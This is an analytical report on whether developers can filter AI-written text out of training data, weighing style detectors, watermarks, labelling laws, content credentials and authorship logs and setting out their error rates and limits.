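A filter's *recall* is the share of AI-written pages it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of human pages it wrongly removes. Suppose a developer collects a million new pages, 350,000 written by AI and 650,000 by humans. That is 35% AI-written, roughly the share that studies have found among recent English pages. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would remove 6,500 of the human pages and keep 643,500.

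| Recall | AI pages left | Human pages left | AI share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,000 | 643,500 | 1.1% |
| 90% | 35,000 | 643,500 | 5.2% |
| 60% | 140,000 | 643,500 | 17.9% |

Recall largely determines how clean the result is. The false positive rate hardly affects that, but it determines which people drop out.

If a group wrote 5% of the human pages, or 32,500, a false positive rate of 1% would remove 325 of them. A rate of 10% for that group would remove 3,250 and reduce its share of the remaining human text from 5% to about 4.6%. Even a loss this small could matter, because the removed pages are the ones that most resemble AI writing, and their authors may differ from the rest of the group in education, age or opinion.

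The developer could restore the group's share by counting each of its surviving pages as 1.1 pages, but this would not bring back the missing kinds of writer. The developer would also need to know who belongs to the group, which is seldom clear from a web page.

### How accurate are current detectors?

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and an equal number from each of four AI models. Pangram did best. The two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, wrongly flagged at most about 2% of human passages in any genre and missed at most 7% of AI passages. The fourth, a free classifier trained on text from GPT-2, wrongly flagged 31% to 78% of human passages, depending on genre. These results make all four detectors look slightly more accurate than they are, because Jabarian and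 Imas set the thresholds using the same passages.

Length affects how often detectors mistake human writing for AI writing. Pangram made no such mistakes on novels and CVs, which averaged 800 to 1,000 words, but it flagged up to 2.5% of human passages in one genre when they were under 50 words. Many online comments about moral and political questions are that short.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran a harder test on the June 2026 versions of the three commercial detectors. It showed AI models five passages by a well-known writer and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest genre to detect, and Pangram missed almost half of Gemini's scientific imitations. The detectors missed almost nothing when the models were given only a plain request.

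AI text from real websites can be even harder to detect. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested detectors on 105 articles from sites that earlier reporting had identified as producers of low-quality AI text. Pangram missed 31% of them and GPTZero missed about 30%. The study had to assume that AI wrote every article, so people may have written some of the articles counted as misses.

The table gives results for Pangram, though the version differs between studies.

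| Source | Text | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Novels and CVs | 0% | 0% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Product reviews, about 80 words | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Restaurant reviews, about 130 words | 0.75% | 0–2% |
| Epoch AI | 500 words, plain request | 0% | 0% |
| Epoch AI | 500 words, imitating a writer | 0% | 10% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | Articles from suspected AI sites | Not measured | 31% |

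If a filter missed 31% of the AI pages in the example above, AI would have written about 14% of the remaining pages. If it missed 2%, the share would be about 1%. The miss rate depends mostly on how people produce AI text for the web, which laboratory tests with plain requests represent poorly.

Accuracy falls further when a model has edited human writing. Desai and colleagues tested chatbots on human texts that a model had rewritten or polished, sometimes changing only about 2% of the words. The best chatbots identified about 80% of these texts as containing AI prose, compared with more than 95% of fully AI-written texts.

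There is much less evidence for other languages. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English documents from their false positive count because they suspected machine translation had been used in them. The near-zero rate for English is therefore weak evidence of how often a detector would wrongly discard an essay in Swahili or Bengali.

### Are detectors still biased against non-native writers?

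In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English-language exam. The detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays as AI-written on average, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91, as Schnell (2026) recounts in *Who Wrote This?*. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025).

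The detectors probably made these errors because they relied on predictability. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text easier for a language model to predict. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT make the essays' word choices sound more native, the false positive rate fell to 12%, even though the essays now included AI edits.

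At a rate of 61%, the group in the earlier example would fall from 5% of the human text to about 2%. Filtering a value anchor with those detectors would have removed much of what non-native speakers wrote in English.

Newer detectors have removed most of this bias, at least for formal essays. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of people who applied before ChatGPT, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. The researchers found no evidence of a higher rate of false flags for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

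These applicants probably wrote better English than many people who post online, and their essays were 250 to 500 words long. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, a plagiarism-detection company, found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than 300 words. The paper also mentions anecdotal reports that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but anecdotes can't show how often this happens.

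The low error rates also depend on counting only texts that the detector labels as AI-written. When Isley and colleagues also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's false positive rate for individual essays rose about tenfold. A developer who wanted to exclude AI-assisted text would need to count those "mixed" labels and accept more false positives.

### Errors in the test sets

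A detector's measured accuracy is only as reliable as the texts used to test it. In *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, Dingfelder and Riess (2025) examined DetectRL, a popular set of 56,000 texts for training and testing detectors. They found that 98.5% of the texts from Anthropic's Claude contained obvious giveaways. Most of these opened with a phrase such as "Here is", which a chatbot adds before the requested text, and some were refusals to do the task.

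A classifier trained on such data can learn to spot the opening phrase and little else. It will score well on a test set with the same flaw but badly on web pages, where people have usually deleted the phrase. Dingfelder and Riess showed that their classifier relied on these phrases and that they could mislead it by adding one to human text. They published a cleaned version of the dataset.

Human samples can contain AI text too. Desai and colleagues found web pages from before 2022 with AI-written summaries added later, and excluded them from their false positive count. Claude Opus 5.5 made a different error with dates, sometimes arguing that a text must be human because it mentioned a date before chatbots existed. When it used this argument on AI prose that expressed human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%.

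### What does filtering do to the trained model?

There is little direct evidence. For pretraining, the closest is Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 account of building a large web dataset. The researchers trained pairs of small models on each Common Crawl snapshot and noticed that recent snapshots produced strong models. They had no reliable way to identify AI text, so to explore whether it was responsible, they counted phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". These phrases became much more common after early 2023.

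They concluded that AI text did not seem to drastically harm small models and might even help them, but that larger models could respond differently. They did not test the effect of removing the AI text, and the snapshots differed in other ways. The amount of AI text on the web has also grown greatly since then.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested a filter, though only in fine-tuning. Over ten generations, they trained two small models on a mix of human text and earlier models' output. They drew training examples at random, giving a better chance to those that a detector rated as more human, rather than deleting suspected AI text. This prevented the decline in quality that occurred without the filter.

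With equal amounts of human and AI text, the method even beat a perfect filter that removed every AI example, so some of the AI text evidently improved quality. The experiment didn't examine which opinions those useful examples expressed, which a developer worried about values would want to know.

Neither study measured values, so it appears to be an open question whether filtering a pretraining corpus keeps a model's moral or political views closer to people's. A direct test would train one model on recent web text and another on a filtered version of the same text, give both the same post-training, and compare their answers with human survey responses.

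Developers also add AI text to their training data on purpose. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA used models to rephrase web pages and get more training data from them, partly because strict quality filters had been discarding about 90% of the web text. Filtering AI pages out of web data would not remove text that a company adds this way, though the company could still keep a separate anchor of human text.

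AI can also influence a corpus by choosing which human text stays in. To make an educational version of its dataset, Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 rate 500,000 samples for educational value, trained a small classifier on most of those ratings, and used the classifier to discard 92% of the data. People may have written every remaining page, and a detector wouldn't reveal that a model helped choose them.

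### Whose writing gets through?

Detectors sort text by style, but an anchor is supposed to record people's views. Suppose a nurse who speaks English as a second language writes down what she thinks about assisted dying and has a chatbot rewrite it. Suppose also that a columnist asks a chatbot for the best arguments on the same subject, adopts them, and writes an article in his own style. A filter would probably discard the nurse's text and keep the columnist's, even though AI shaped only the columnist's opinion.

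Desai and colleagues tested a case similar to the columnist's, using stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Pangram classified 96% of them as human. This was correct by its own standard, because it classifies text by who wrote the prose.

Detectors of AI ideas are beginning to appear. In a small sample of these stories, one called IdeaLens recognised the AI ideas in 68%, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 98%. But a story built from a model's ideas is a fairly easy case. The columnist's is harder, because his arguments also appear in many articles by people who never used a chatbot, and his text may not show where he found them.

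The nurse's case may be common. In 2025, 69% of international applicants in Isley and colleagues' study submitted at least one essay that GPTZero classified as AI-written, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. Even a filter with no false positives would therefore remove more writing by international applicants. Younger applicants also used AI more, so the remaining essays would come disproportionately from older applicants.

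Someone who revises a chatbot's draft can make it look more human. In one test by Thai and colleagues, the EditLens score of AI text fell by 0.33 on average after people edited it. A careful editor might change the style enough to pass the filter while keeping every argument the model supplied.

The selection could become stronger as people pick up habits from models. A student who has read thousands of chatbot answers may start to write like one, and a detector could then reject essays that the student wrote alone. False positive rates measured on text from before 2022 would not reveal this problem. Measuring it would require new writing that people verifiably wrote without AI.

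## Can watermarks and labelling laws do the filtering?

Style-based detectors can only estimate where a text came from. A watermark reduces some of that uncertainty, because anyone with the right key can check for the pattern the AI company embedded. Since August 2026, EU law has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated text. A mark is strong evidence that a model generated the text. But much of the AI text on the web has no mark, and AI developers usually can't read the marks other companies use.

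### How a green list works

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the scheme that is easiest to follow. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token to seed a random number generator and randomly splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green token. This multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, or about 7.4 if δ is 2.

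Suppose a model gives "happy" and "glad" a 50% chance each of being the next word, and only "happy" is green. The boost raises the chance of "happy" to 88%. After "Barack", however, the model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red and every other word is green, its probability only falls to 99.3%. The scheme therefore mainly affects choices between words that would serve about equally well.

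The lists change at every step, so the scheme doesn't favour any word throughout. Anyone who knows how the program makes the lists can rebuild them and count the green tokens without access to the model. If a text has *T* tokens, of which *g* are green, and the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the test score is

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the count. With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, a human writer would use about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens scores 30/7.1, or 4.2. If someone rewords it and the count drops to 112, the score falls to 1.7, which about one human text in 22 would reach by chance.

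Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of *z* = 4. They tested 200-token passages that continued news-like web text. The average passage had 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% passed the threshold. Those that didn't were mostly predictable text, including passages that the model had memorised from human writers.

They also estimated how many green tokens to expect based on how freely the model can choose its words, which they measured as spike entropy, *S*. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, a passage of *T* tokens should contain at least 0.88 × *T* × *S* green ones on average. When every word is forced, *S* is about 0.57, so the minimum for 200 tokens is 100, the same as chance. When the model can choose freely among many words, *S* is close to 1 and the minimum rises to about 176. The test passages had an average *S* of 0.81.

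### False alarms on a billion pages

About 3 in 100,000 human texts exceed *z* = 4 by chance, so the test would flag about 32,000 of a billion human pages. This is a tiny loss for a filter, whereas a style detector with a 1% false positive rate would discard ten million pages.

The calculation treats every token in a human text as a separate coin toss, but repetition breaks that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a page that repeats the name 50 times gets 50 green tokens from a single toss. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) points out that even then, the stated error rate holds only if the green lists used after different tokens are independent.

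Each company also has its own key, so a developer has to test every page once for each company. Testing for twenty keys at *z* = 4 would wrongly flag about 630,000 of the billion human pages, still less than 0.1%. But published results for newer watermarks often use a false positive rate of 1% per test. Twenty tests at that rate would flag 18% of human pages if their errors were independent. The developer would need stricter thresholds, which would miss more AI text.

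### SynthID-Text and OpenAI's watermark

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in 2026. SynthID-Text runs a tournament among words the model might have used anyway, instead of raising the scores of certain words.

In the simplest case, with one secret key, the program draws two candidates for the next token from the model's ordinary probabilities. It then uses the key, the preceding few tokens and the candidate itself to score each candidate 0 or 1. The score looks random, but anyone with the key can recompute it. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the program breaks ties at random. With *m* keys, there are *m* rounds and 2^*m* candidates.

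If the two candidates are different words, the winner has a 1 unless both have a 0, so it has a 1 three-quarters of the time. If only one word can come next, both candidates are that word, and its number is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The detector averages the numbers over the whole text, and the result is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Across all possible keys, this method also picks each word exactly as often as the model would have without a tournament. SynthID-Text has a stronger setting that makes the watermark easier to detect but distorts the model's word choices.

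Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers. This is good evidence that users don't mind the watermark, but we can learn little from it about how much Gemini text a filter could find on the web. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, add that Google ran the test itself, published only totals, and used the setting designed to leave quality unchanged.

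Nemecek and colleagues tested watermark detection using the open-source version of SynthID-Text and two small open models. They detected fewer than half of the watermarked 200-token passages. On code, their detector did barely better than chance, and between 25% and 31% of the samples were identical with and without the watermark. Deployed watermarks may be easier to detect, because the team used a simple average instead of the trained detector that exists, and couldn't test the settings that Google and Anthropic use.

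OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. It combines green lists with an earlier scheme by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026). The textGrain detection figures below come from Rijo (2026), *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

| Watermark | Text tested | False positive rate | Marked texts found |
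|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 200 tokens | 0.003% | 98.4% |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 200 tokens | 1% | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, open-source version | 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% |
| OpenAI's watermark | 200 tokens | 1% | About 80% |
| OpenAI's watermark | After a quarter of the words change | 1% | 17% |

These tests used different models and texts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the gap is partly deliberate, because the green list gets its strong signal by distorting the model's word choice, which companies selling polished prose want to avoid.

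### Where the mark gets lost

Light editing weakens a watermark, and a thorough rewrite removes it. If an editor who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text made entirely of green tokens, about 600 green tokens would remain, for a score of 6.3. Real watermarks start out weaker, and a second model can reword every sentence in seconds. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, conclude that no strong watermark can resist someone who keeps adapting their attempts to remove it.

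Translation creates errors in both directions. Suppose the nurse in the earlier example writes her essay on assisted dying in Tagalog and has Claude translate it into English. Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark and a filter would discard it, although the views are hers. If someone instead has Claude write an English essay and puts it through a translation tool that adds no watermark, the Tagalog version has no mark and the filter would keep Claude's opinions.

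Short comments are a problem for both watermarks and style detectors. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, put the threshold for very short texts at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. She was answering a complaint about quality, but short texts are also the hardest to detect.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a watermark. All these watermarks act when software picks the next token, and a person who runs the model on their own computer controls that software, so they can leave out the watermarking step.

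#### Who holds the key?

Developers can't use a watermark to filter training data, however reliable it is, unless they can test for it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its text detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. The list doesn't include rival developers that want to filter their training data. OpenAI is also giving researchers access first, according to *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*.

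Companies have reason to be cautious about sharing their watermark detectors, because someone with unlimited access could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared. Nemecek and colleagues note that some watermarks let anyone check for the mark with a public key, but nobody outside the company can forge it. These would solve the access problem, but a public check would still help people who want to remove the mark.

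A company can at least use its own watermark key to find its models' text in its training data. If Anthropic removed marked Claude text before training the next Claude, it would interrupt the most direct route from one model's words to its successor. Text from ChatGPT would remain, along with everything Claude wrote before it had a watermark. Apart from Gemini's output, the main chatbots' text from late 2022 to mid-2026 is mostly unmarked, so watermarks can't rid data from those years of AI text.

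### What do the laws require?

Five sets of rules now deal with marking AI content. The table compares them as filters for value data and gives the dates they began to apply.

| Rules | Cover text? | Require a machine-readable mark? | Exempt editing help? | Can outsiders read the mark? | Forbid removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures (September 2025) | Yes | Yes, in file metadata | No general exemption | Yes, it follows a national standard | Yes, if malicious |
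| EU AI Act, Article 50 (August 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for standard editing | In principle, but access varies | No |
| California's AI Transparency Act (August 2026) | No | Yes, for images, video and audio | Not relevant to text | Yes, through a free public tool | Large platforms only, from 2027 |
| India's amended IT rules (February 2026) | No, only audio and visual content | Yes, where feasible | Yes, for routine editing | Partly, through visible labels | Platforms must not allow it |
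| South Korea's AI Basic Act (January 2026) | Yes | It is one permitted option | No specific exemption | Not required | No |

California's and India's labelling laws can't help much with filtering a text corpus. They mainly cover fake images, recordings and videos, and neither requires a chatbot company to mark essays its chatbot writes.

China's rules look strongest on paper. They cover text, make platforms check for labels, and forbid malicious removal of labels and tools designed for it. But they encourage rather than require watermarks in the content itself. The required machine-readable label is in the file's metadata, so it disappears when someone copies the words into a web page. Many chatbot answers also need a visible notice, which a user can leave out when copying. Providers can also supply a version without the notice if a user asks for one, as long as they explain the user's obligations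 and keep a record for at least six months.

South Korea lets companies choose between a notice that people can see and a mark that machines can read. A company that chooses the visible notice may leave nothing in the text for a filter to find.

#### The European rules

The EU law is the most useful for filtering because it covers text and requires AI output to be detectable. Under Article 50(2), companies that provide systems generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format. The marks must be effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026). That condition gives companies some room to argue that a weak text watermark is the best they can do.

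The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. The July 2026 amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. Most of the chatbots people used last summer had the later deadline, so the full duty has applied for only a few days.

In June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary *Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, which gives practical steps for following the law. Signatories of the relevant section also agreed to build a detector, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that the code doesn't set up a shared system for checking text from different companies.

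The Act separately makes whoever publishes the text responsible for visible labels. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary ‘Code of Practice’*, this duty applies only to AI text on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. A newspaper could therefore publish a column on abortion written entirely by a model without a visible label, provided an editor reviewed it and took responsibility. The invisible mark might survive, but a developer relying on visible labels would mistake the column for a human opinion.

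The law exempts editing from the marking requirement, but companies may mark edited text anyway. Stan (2026) reports in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Claude's watermark flags text the model only proofread. But Anthropic says in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that a proofread text may contain too few of Claude's own choices for the watermark to be detected.

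Anthropic's account fits the mathematics better, at least for light corrections. When a model copies a sentence and fixes a comma, it has almost no choice of words, and words it had no choice about carry no watermark signal. A request to improve the style gives the model more choice, so the watermark is stronger. But nobody outside the company has measured how often Claude's detector flags human writing that Claude has edited. Until someone does, a developer can't tell how many people a filter would exclude because they wanted help with their English.

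### Are companies complying?

The widest check so far covers images rather than text. The news site Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large AI providers soon after the EU and California laws took effect in August 2026, as reported in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven providers had none. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every test image made with its own company's tool. Text is harder to mark than an image, so text detectors will probably do no better.

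The big chatbot companies differ in how widely they apply text watermarks. Anthropic marks Claude's output worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark by region. It now lists all its supported models as watermarked, including those released before August, although six older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes certain settings. OpenAI had a narrower plan. In October it was preparing to mark ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks, and business customers who use its models through their own software could opt in. Under that plan, an essay ChatGPT wrote for a student in Ohio would have no watermark.

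#### Checking a watermark from outside

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026), an outsider, tried to check Anthropic's watermark without a key. He had Claude models copy out a sentence containing a 40-digit number and finish it with one of four fruits, and he varied the sentence and the number's last digit. SynthID-Text bases each choice on the tokens just before it, so with this watermark a given number should push the model towards the same fruits in every sentence.

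In September, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was watermarked, showed this pattern. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, which were not yet watermarked, did not. By November, Anthropic listed both as watermarked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5 now showed a pattern very similar to Fable's, but Haiku 4.5 still did not show it.

The size of the effect is weak evidence of a watermark, because an open model without one produced an equally large shift. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence, since Desyatirikov used the same prompts both times. The result for Fable was still inconclusive by his own rules. Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some numbers than others, which could have created a false pattern. Several Claude models probably have the watermark, but confirming this or explaining the result for Haiku would require Anthropic's detector.

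*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule* (Byrne, 2026) reported on 2 December, when the grace period for older systems ended, that large AI companies were still struggling to let people check text for watermarks. Aaronson, who once worked on watermarking at OpenAI, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detection tools.

### How much AI text would a filter catch?

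A watermark filter catches an AI-written page only if the law covers the system that wrote it, the company marked the text, and the mark is still readable after people have copied and edited it. The share of AI text it catches is therefore a product:

share caught = share covered × share of that marked × share of that still readable

Nobody has measured these shares for the web, so the table's figures are invented, except for 17% and 80%, which match the published results for OpenAI's watermark. The table starts with the same million pages as the earlier style-detector example, and models wrote 350,000 of them. It ignores false positives and assumes that the developer can use every company's detector.

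| Case | Covered | Marked | Still readable | AI text caught | AI share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 40% | 50% | 17% | 3% | 34% |
| Middle | 60% | 60% | 50% | 18% | 31% |
| Optimistic | 90% | 90% | 80% | 65% | 16% |

In the middle case, the filter lowers the AI share only from 35% to 31%. If every covered company marked all its text, the filter would still catch only 30% of AI text, because some systems would be outside the law and half of the marks would be unreadable. The optimistic case is only slightly better than a style detector that misses 40% of AI text.

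Watermarks could still be useful alongside style detectors, because the two fail for different reasons. Text from a watermarked model still carries the watermark when it imitates a novelist well enough to fool a style detector. If a style detector missed 31% of the AI pages and a watermark test then caught 18% of those, the AI share of the remaining pages would fall from about 14% to about 12%. The real gain might be smaller, since a site that mass-produces articles can pick a model without a watermark.

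#### What a missing mark means

In the middle case, 937,000 pages have no readable mark, and models wrote 287,000 of them. Finding no mark on a page therefore raises the chance that a human wrote it only from 65% to 69%, so the developer learns little about that page from the test.

A readable mark is much more informative. The filter finds 63,000 marked AI pages, and even if it ran twenty separate tests at *z* = 4, it would wrongly flag only about 400 human pages. More than 99% of the flagged pages would therefore contain AI wording, though some might be AI translations of human writing.

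Filtering by marks would also tend to remove text from people who use AI openly and keep text from people who hide it. Someone who wants to pass off a chatbot's essay as their own has a reason to reword it or use an unmarked model. The nurse who had her essay translated has no such reason and may not even know about the watermark.

None of the five laws requires people to mark what they write themselves, so the filter can't distinguish a human essay from an unmarked AI essay. Evidence that a person wrote a text has to come from the writer.

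## Can writers prove that they wrote a text themselves?

As evidence that a text is theirs, writers can have their software sign a record of the file, let a program log their typing, sign a legal promise, or prove that a real person owns the account. All of these make deception harder, but someone who types out a chatbot's essay word for word can still get past most of them.

### What a content credential contains

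Content credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that includes technology and media companies. Suppose the nurse from the earlier examples writes a new essay on assisted dying, this time without a chatbot, and exports it as a PDF from an editor that supports the standard. Under the specification published by C2PA (2026), the editor then builds a record in four steps:

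1. It collects statements about the file, called assertions. One has to record whether the editor created the file or opened an existing one. Others can list edits or the type of source.
2. It computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash.
3. It lists the assertions, including the hash, in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key.
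4. It embeds the whole record in the PDF.

A reader's software verifies the signature, checks whether the signer's certificate comes from a trusted issuer, and recomputes the hash. If everything matches, neither the essay nor the statements about it have changed since the editor signed them.

The statements can still be false or incomplete. Under C2PA's principles, the check covers only whether the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and are "free from tampering". If the nurse had copied the essay from a chatbot on her phone, the editor would have produced the same valid record, because it did create the file.

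The standard is better suited to photographs than to text. A camera signs a record of light that reached its own sensor, but a text editor has no comparable evidence of where a sentence came from.

The basic record doesn't identify the writer either. Since January 2024, C2PA's own list of trusted certificates has covered hardware and software, and the group has removed named people from the core format. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, from a working group on creators' statements, describes an add-on that lets a named person sign as well. That signature generally means the person authorised the work or took an active part in producing it, so a politician could truthfully sign a speech that a chatbot wrote for her.

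### Why plain text loses its record

When someone copies the words out of the nurse's PDF, the record isn't copied with them, because plain text contains only characters. The same is true of China's metadata labels.

Version 2.3 of the standard, published around the start of 2026, addresses this by hiding the record in the text itself. It uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. These invisible characters normally select the form of the character before them. A 5,000-byte record therefore adds 5,000 invisible characters, about the number of characters in an 800-word essay.

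Someone who copies the whole essay also copies the record. But software puts the record at the end of the text, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, so someone who copies two paragraphs from the middle won't copy it. Correcting a typo leaves the record in place, but the text no longer matches the hash. Removing the invisible characters leaves the visible essay unchanged, with no sign that it ever had a record.

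People who maintain Unicode, the standard for representing text on computers, dislike the scheme. Constable and Hadley (2026) point out in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for them. They suspect that the EU's marking law made the matter urgent, which suggests that the scheme was meant mainly to label AI output rather than to protect human writers. The Unicode committee discussed the scheme's fragility, security and conformance the same month and recommended formal contact with C2PA (Unicode Consortium, *Approved Minutes of UTC Meeting 186*, 2026).

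The later version 2.4 has three methods for text. Software can insert the invisible characters, put a visible block in a comment or at the top of a document, or attach the record to the code of a web page. C2PA recommends the invisible characters only where nothing else is feasible, according to the documentation for *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, a program that implements them.

None of the three methods fits well with how developers usually build training sets. Their programs typically extract the visible text from a page and throw away the surrounding code, along with any record stored in it. Routine cleaning can also delete invisible characters. To use the credentials, a developer would have to check them on each page before extracting the text, then store the result with the text.

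Publishers can also keep records in a searchable repository outside the text, which C2PA suggests for formats that can't hold a record. A developer could then look up an essay by a fingerprint of its contents, even if someone had stripped the original record. This would work only if the fingerprint tolerated small edits and the repository still existed.

### Logs of the writing process

A log kept while a text is being written provides evidence of who wrote it. The revision history in a word processor shows how a document changed between saved versions. A keystroke log is more detailed and can include every pause and deletion.

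Grammarly's *Authorship*, a commercial example, records which text the writer typed, pasted or produced with AI. It works in Microsoft Word, Google Docs and a popular system for submitting coursework. The writer decides whether to share the resulting report. Teachers who receive one may see percentages, colour-coded text, the sources of pasted passages and a replay of the writing, according to St. John's University's *How do I view a student's Grammarly Authorship submission*.

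Plagiarism Today's *How Grammarly Launders AI-Generated Content* (2025) includes the report for one of the site's own articles. The software classified 92% of the text as typed and 3% as typed with spelling and grammar corrections. Another 2% came from a news article that the writer had cited. The remaining 3%, of "unknown" origin, was the opening sentence, which the writer had copied from another editor where tracking was off. The report gave a total writing time of 1 hour and 40 minutes, which the writer considered roughly correct.

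A log can fail to show that a person wrote a sentence themselves. Grammarly Authorship needs access to the clipboard, which holds whatever the user last copied, to name the source of pasted text. Tarleton State University's *Grammarly for Education* explains that without this access, pasted text appears only as copied from an unknown source. Students can stop the tracking at any time.

For value data, accepting AI text as human-written is a more serious error than rejecting human text. Someone can read a chatbot's answer on a phone and type it into the tracked document. Copying a 1,000-word essay this way takes 25 minutes at 40 words a minute, and the software records only typed text.

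Typing rhythm might reveal whether someone is composing a text or copying it. People who are composing tend to stop, delete and go back, while people who are copying type more steadily. In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Crossley, Tian and colleagues used these patterns to train a classifier that distinguished composed essays from transcribed ones with 99% accuracy.

If that accuracy held in practice, it would be very useful. If 100 of 1,000 submitted essays were copied from a screen and the classifier made errors 1% of the time in each direction, it would admit one copied essay and wrongly reject nine honest ones. But the accuracy may not hold against people who are trying to cheat, because people who copy text for a study have little reason to disguise it. A cheat could pause, make mistakes and rearrange paragraphs, and programs can already type out a finished text with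 human-looking delays.

Authorship's reports include a label for an "unnatural typing pattern", according to *Can Google Docs Grammarly actually tell what text is AI-generated vs human-created*, a blog post by the marketing agency Brafton. Before using this label to select value data, a developer would need to know how often it is wrong, especially for slow typists and people who dictate.

### A signed promise

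The Authors Guild's Human Authored mark relies on the author's promise rather than a recording of the writing process. An author registers a book and signs a licence agreement stating that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. In March 2026, the Guild opened the scheme to anyone whose book is published in the United States. The Society of Authors runs the British version.

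The current rules are stricter about ideas than the 2025 version. According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, authors may use AI for outlining and brainstorming "only at a very high level". The formal definition still covers only the text, but using AI to develop characters or plot goes against the spirit of the mark, even if no AI wording ends up in the book. Correcting spelling is fine, but having AI rewrite whole sentences can disqualify a manuscript.

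The Guild doesn't test the books before granting the mark. It says it knows of no truly reliable test, and compares its system to publishing contracts, in which authors promise that their work is original and publishers trust them. To discourage fraud, it verifies each author's identity, limits how many new titles an author can register in a year, and keeps a public database of registered books. Members pay nothing, and others pay $10 per title.

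An author who lies breaks the licence and infringes the Guild's trademark, and may be committing consumer fraud. The Guild relies on its own monitoring and reports from the public to find such cases. It expects to need at least one employee for this work and says enforcement could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

These penalties probably deter established authors most, since they have a reputation and royalties to lose. They are less likely to deter someone who publishes under a pen name and expects nobody to look closely. The Guild could catch more of these people by running a detector on registered books and having a person investigate the ones it flags. A book gives a detector plenty of text, though some careful imitations would still get through.

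### One person, one account

Personhood credentials address a different kind of deception, in which one operator can run thousands of accounts that appear to belong to different people. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose that governments or other trusted bodies issue digital credentials to real people, with each issuer giving a person at most one.

The holder could then prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Each site would see a different pseudonym, so sites couldn't combine their records to track the person. A site could still limit each person to one account.

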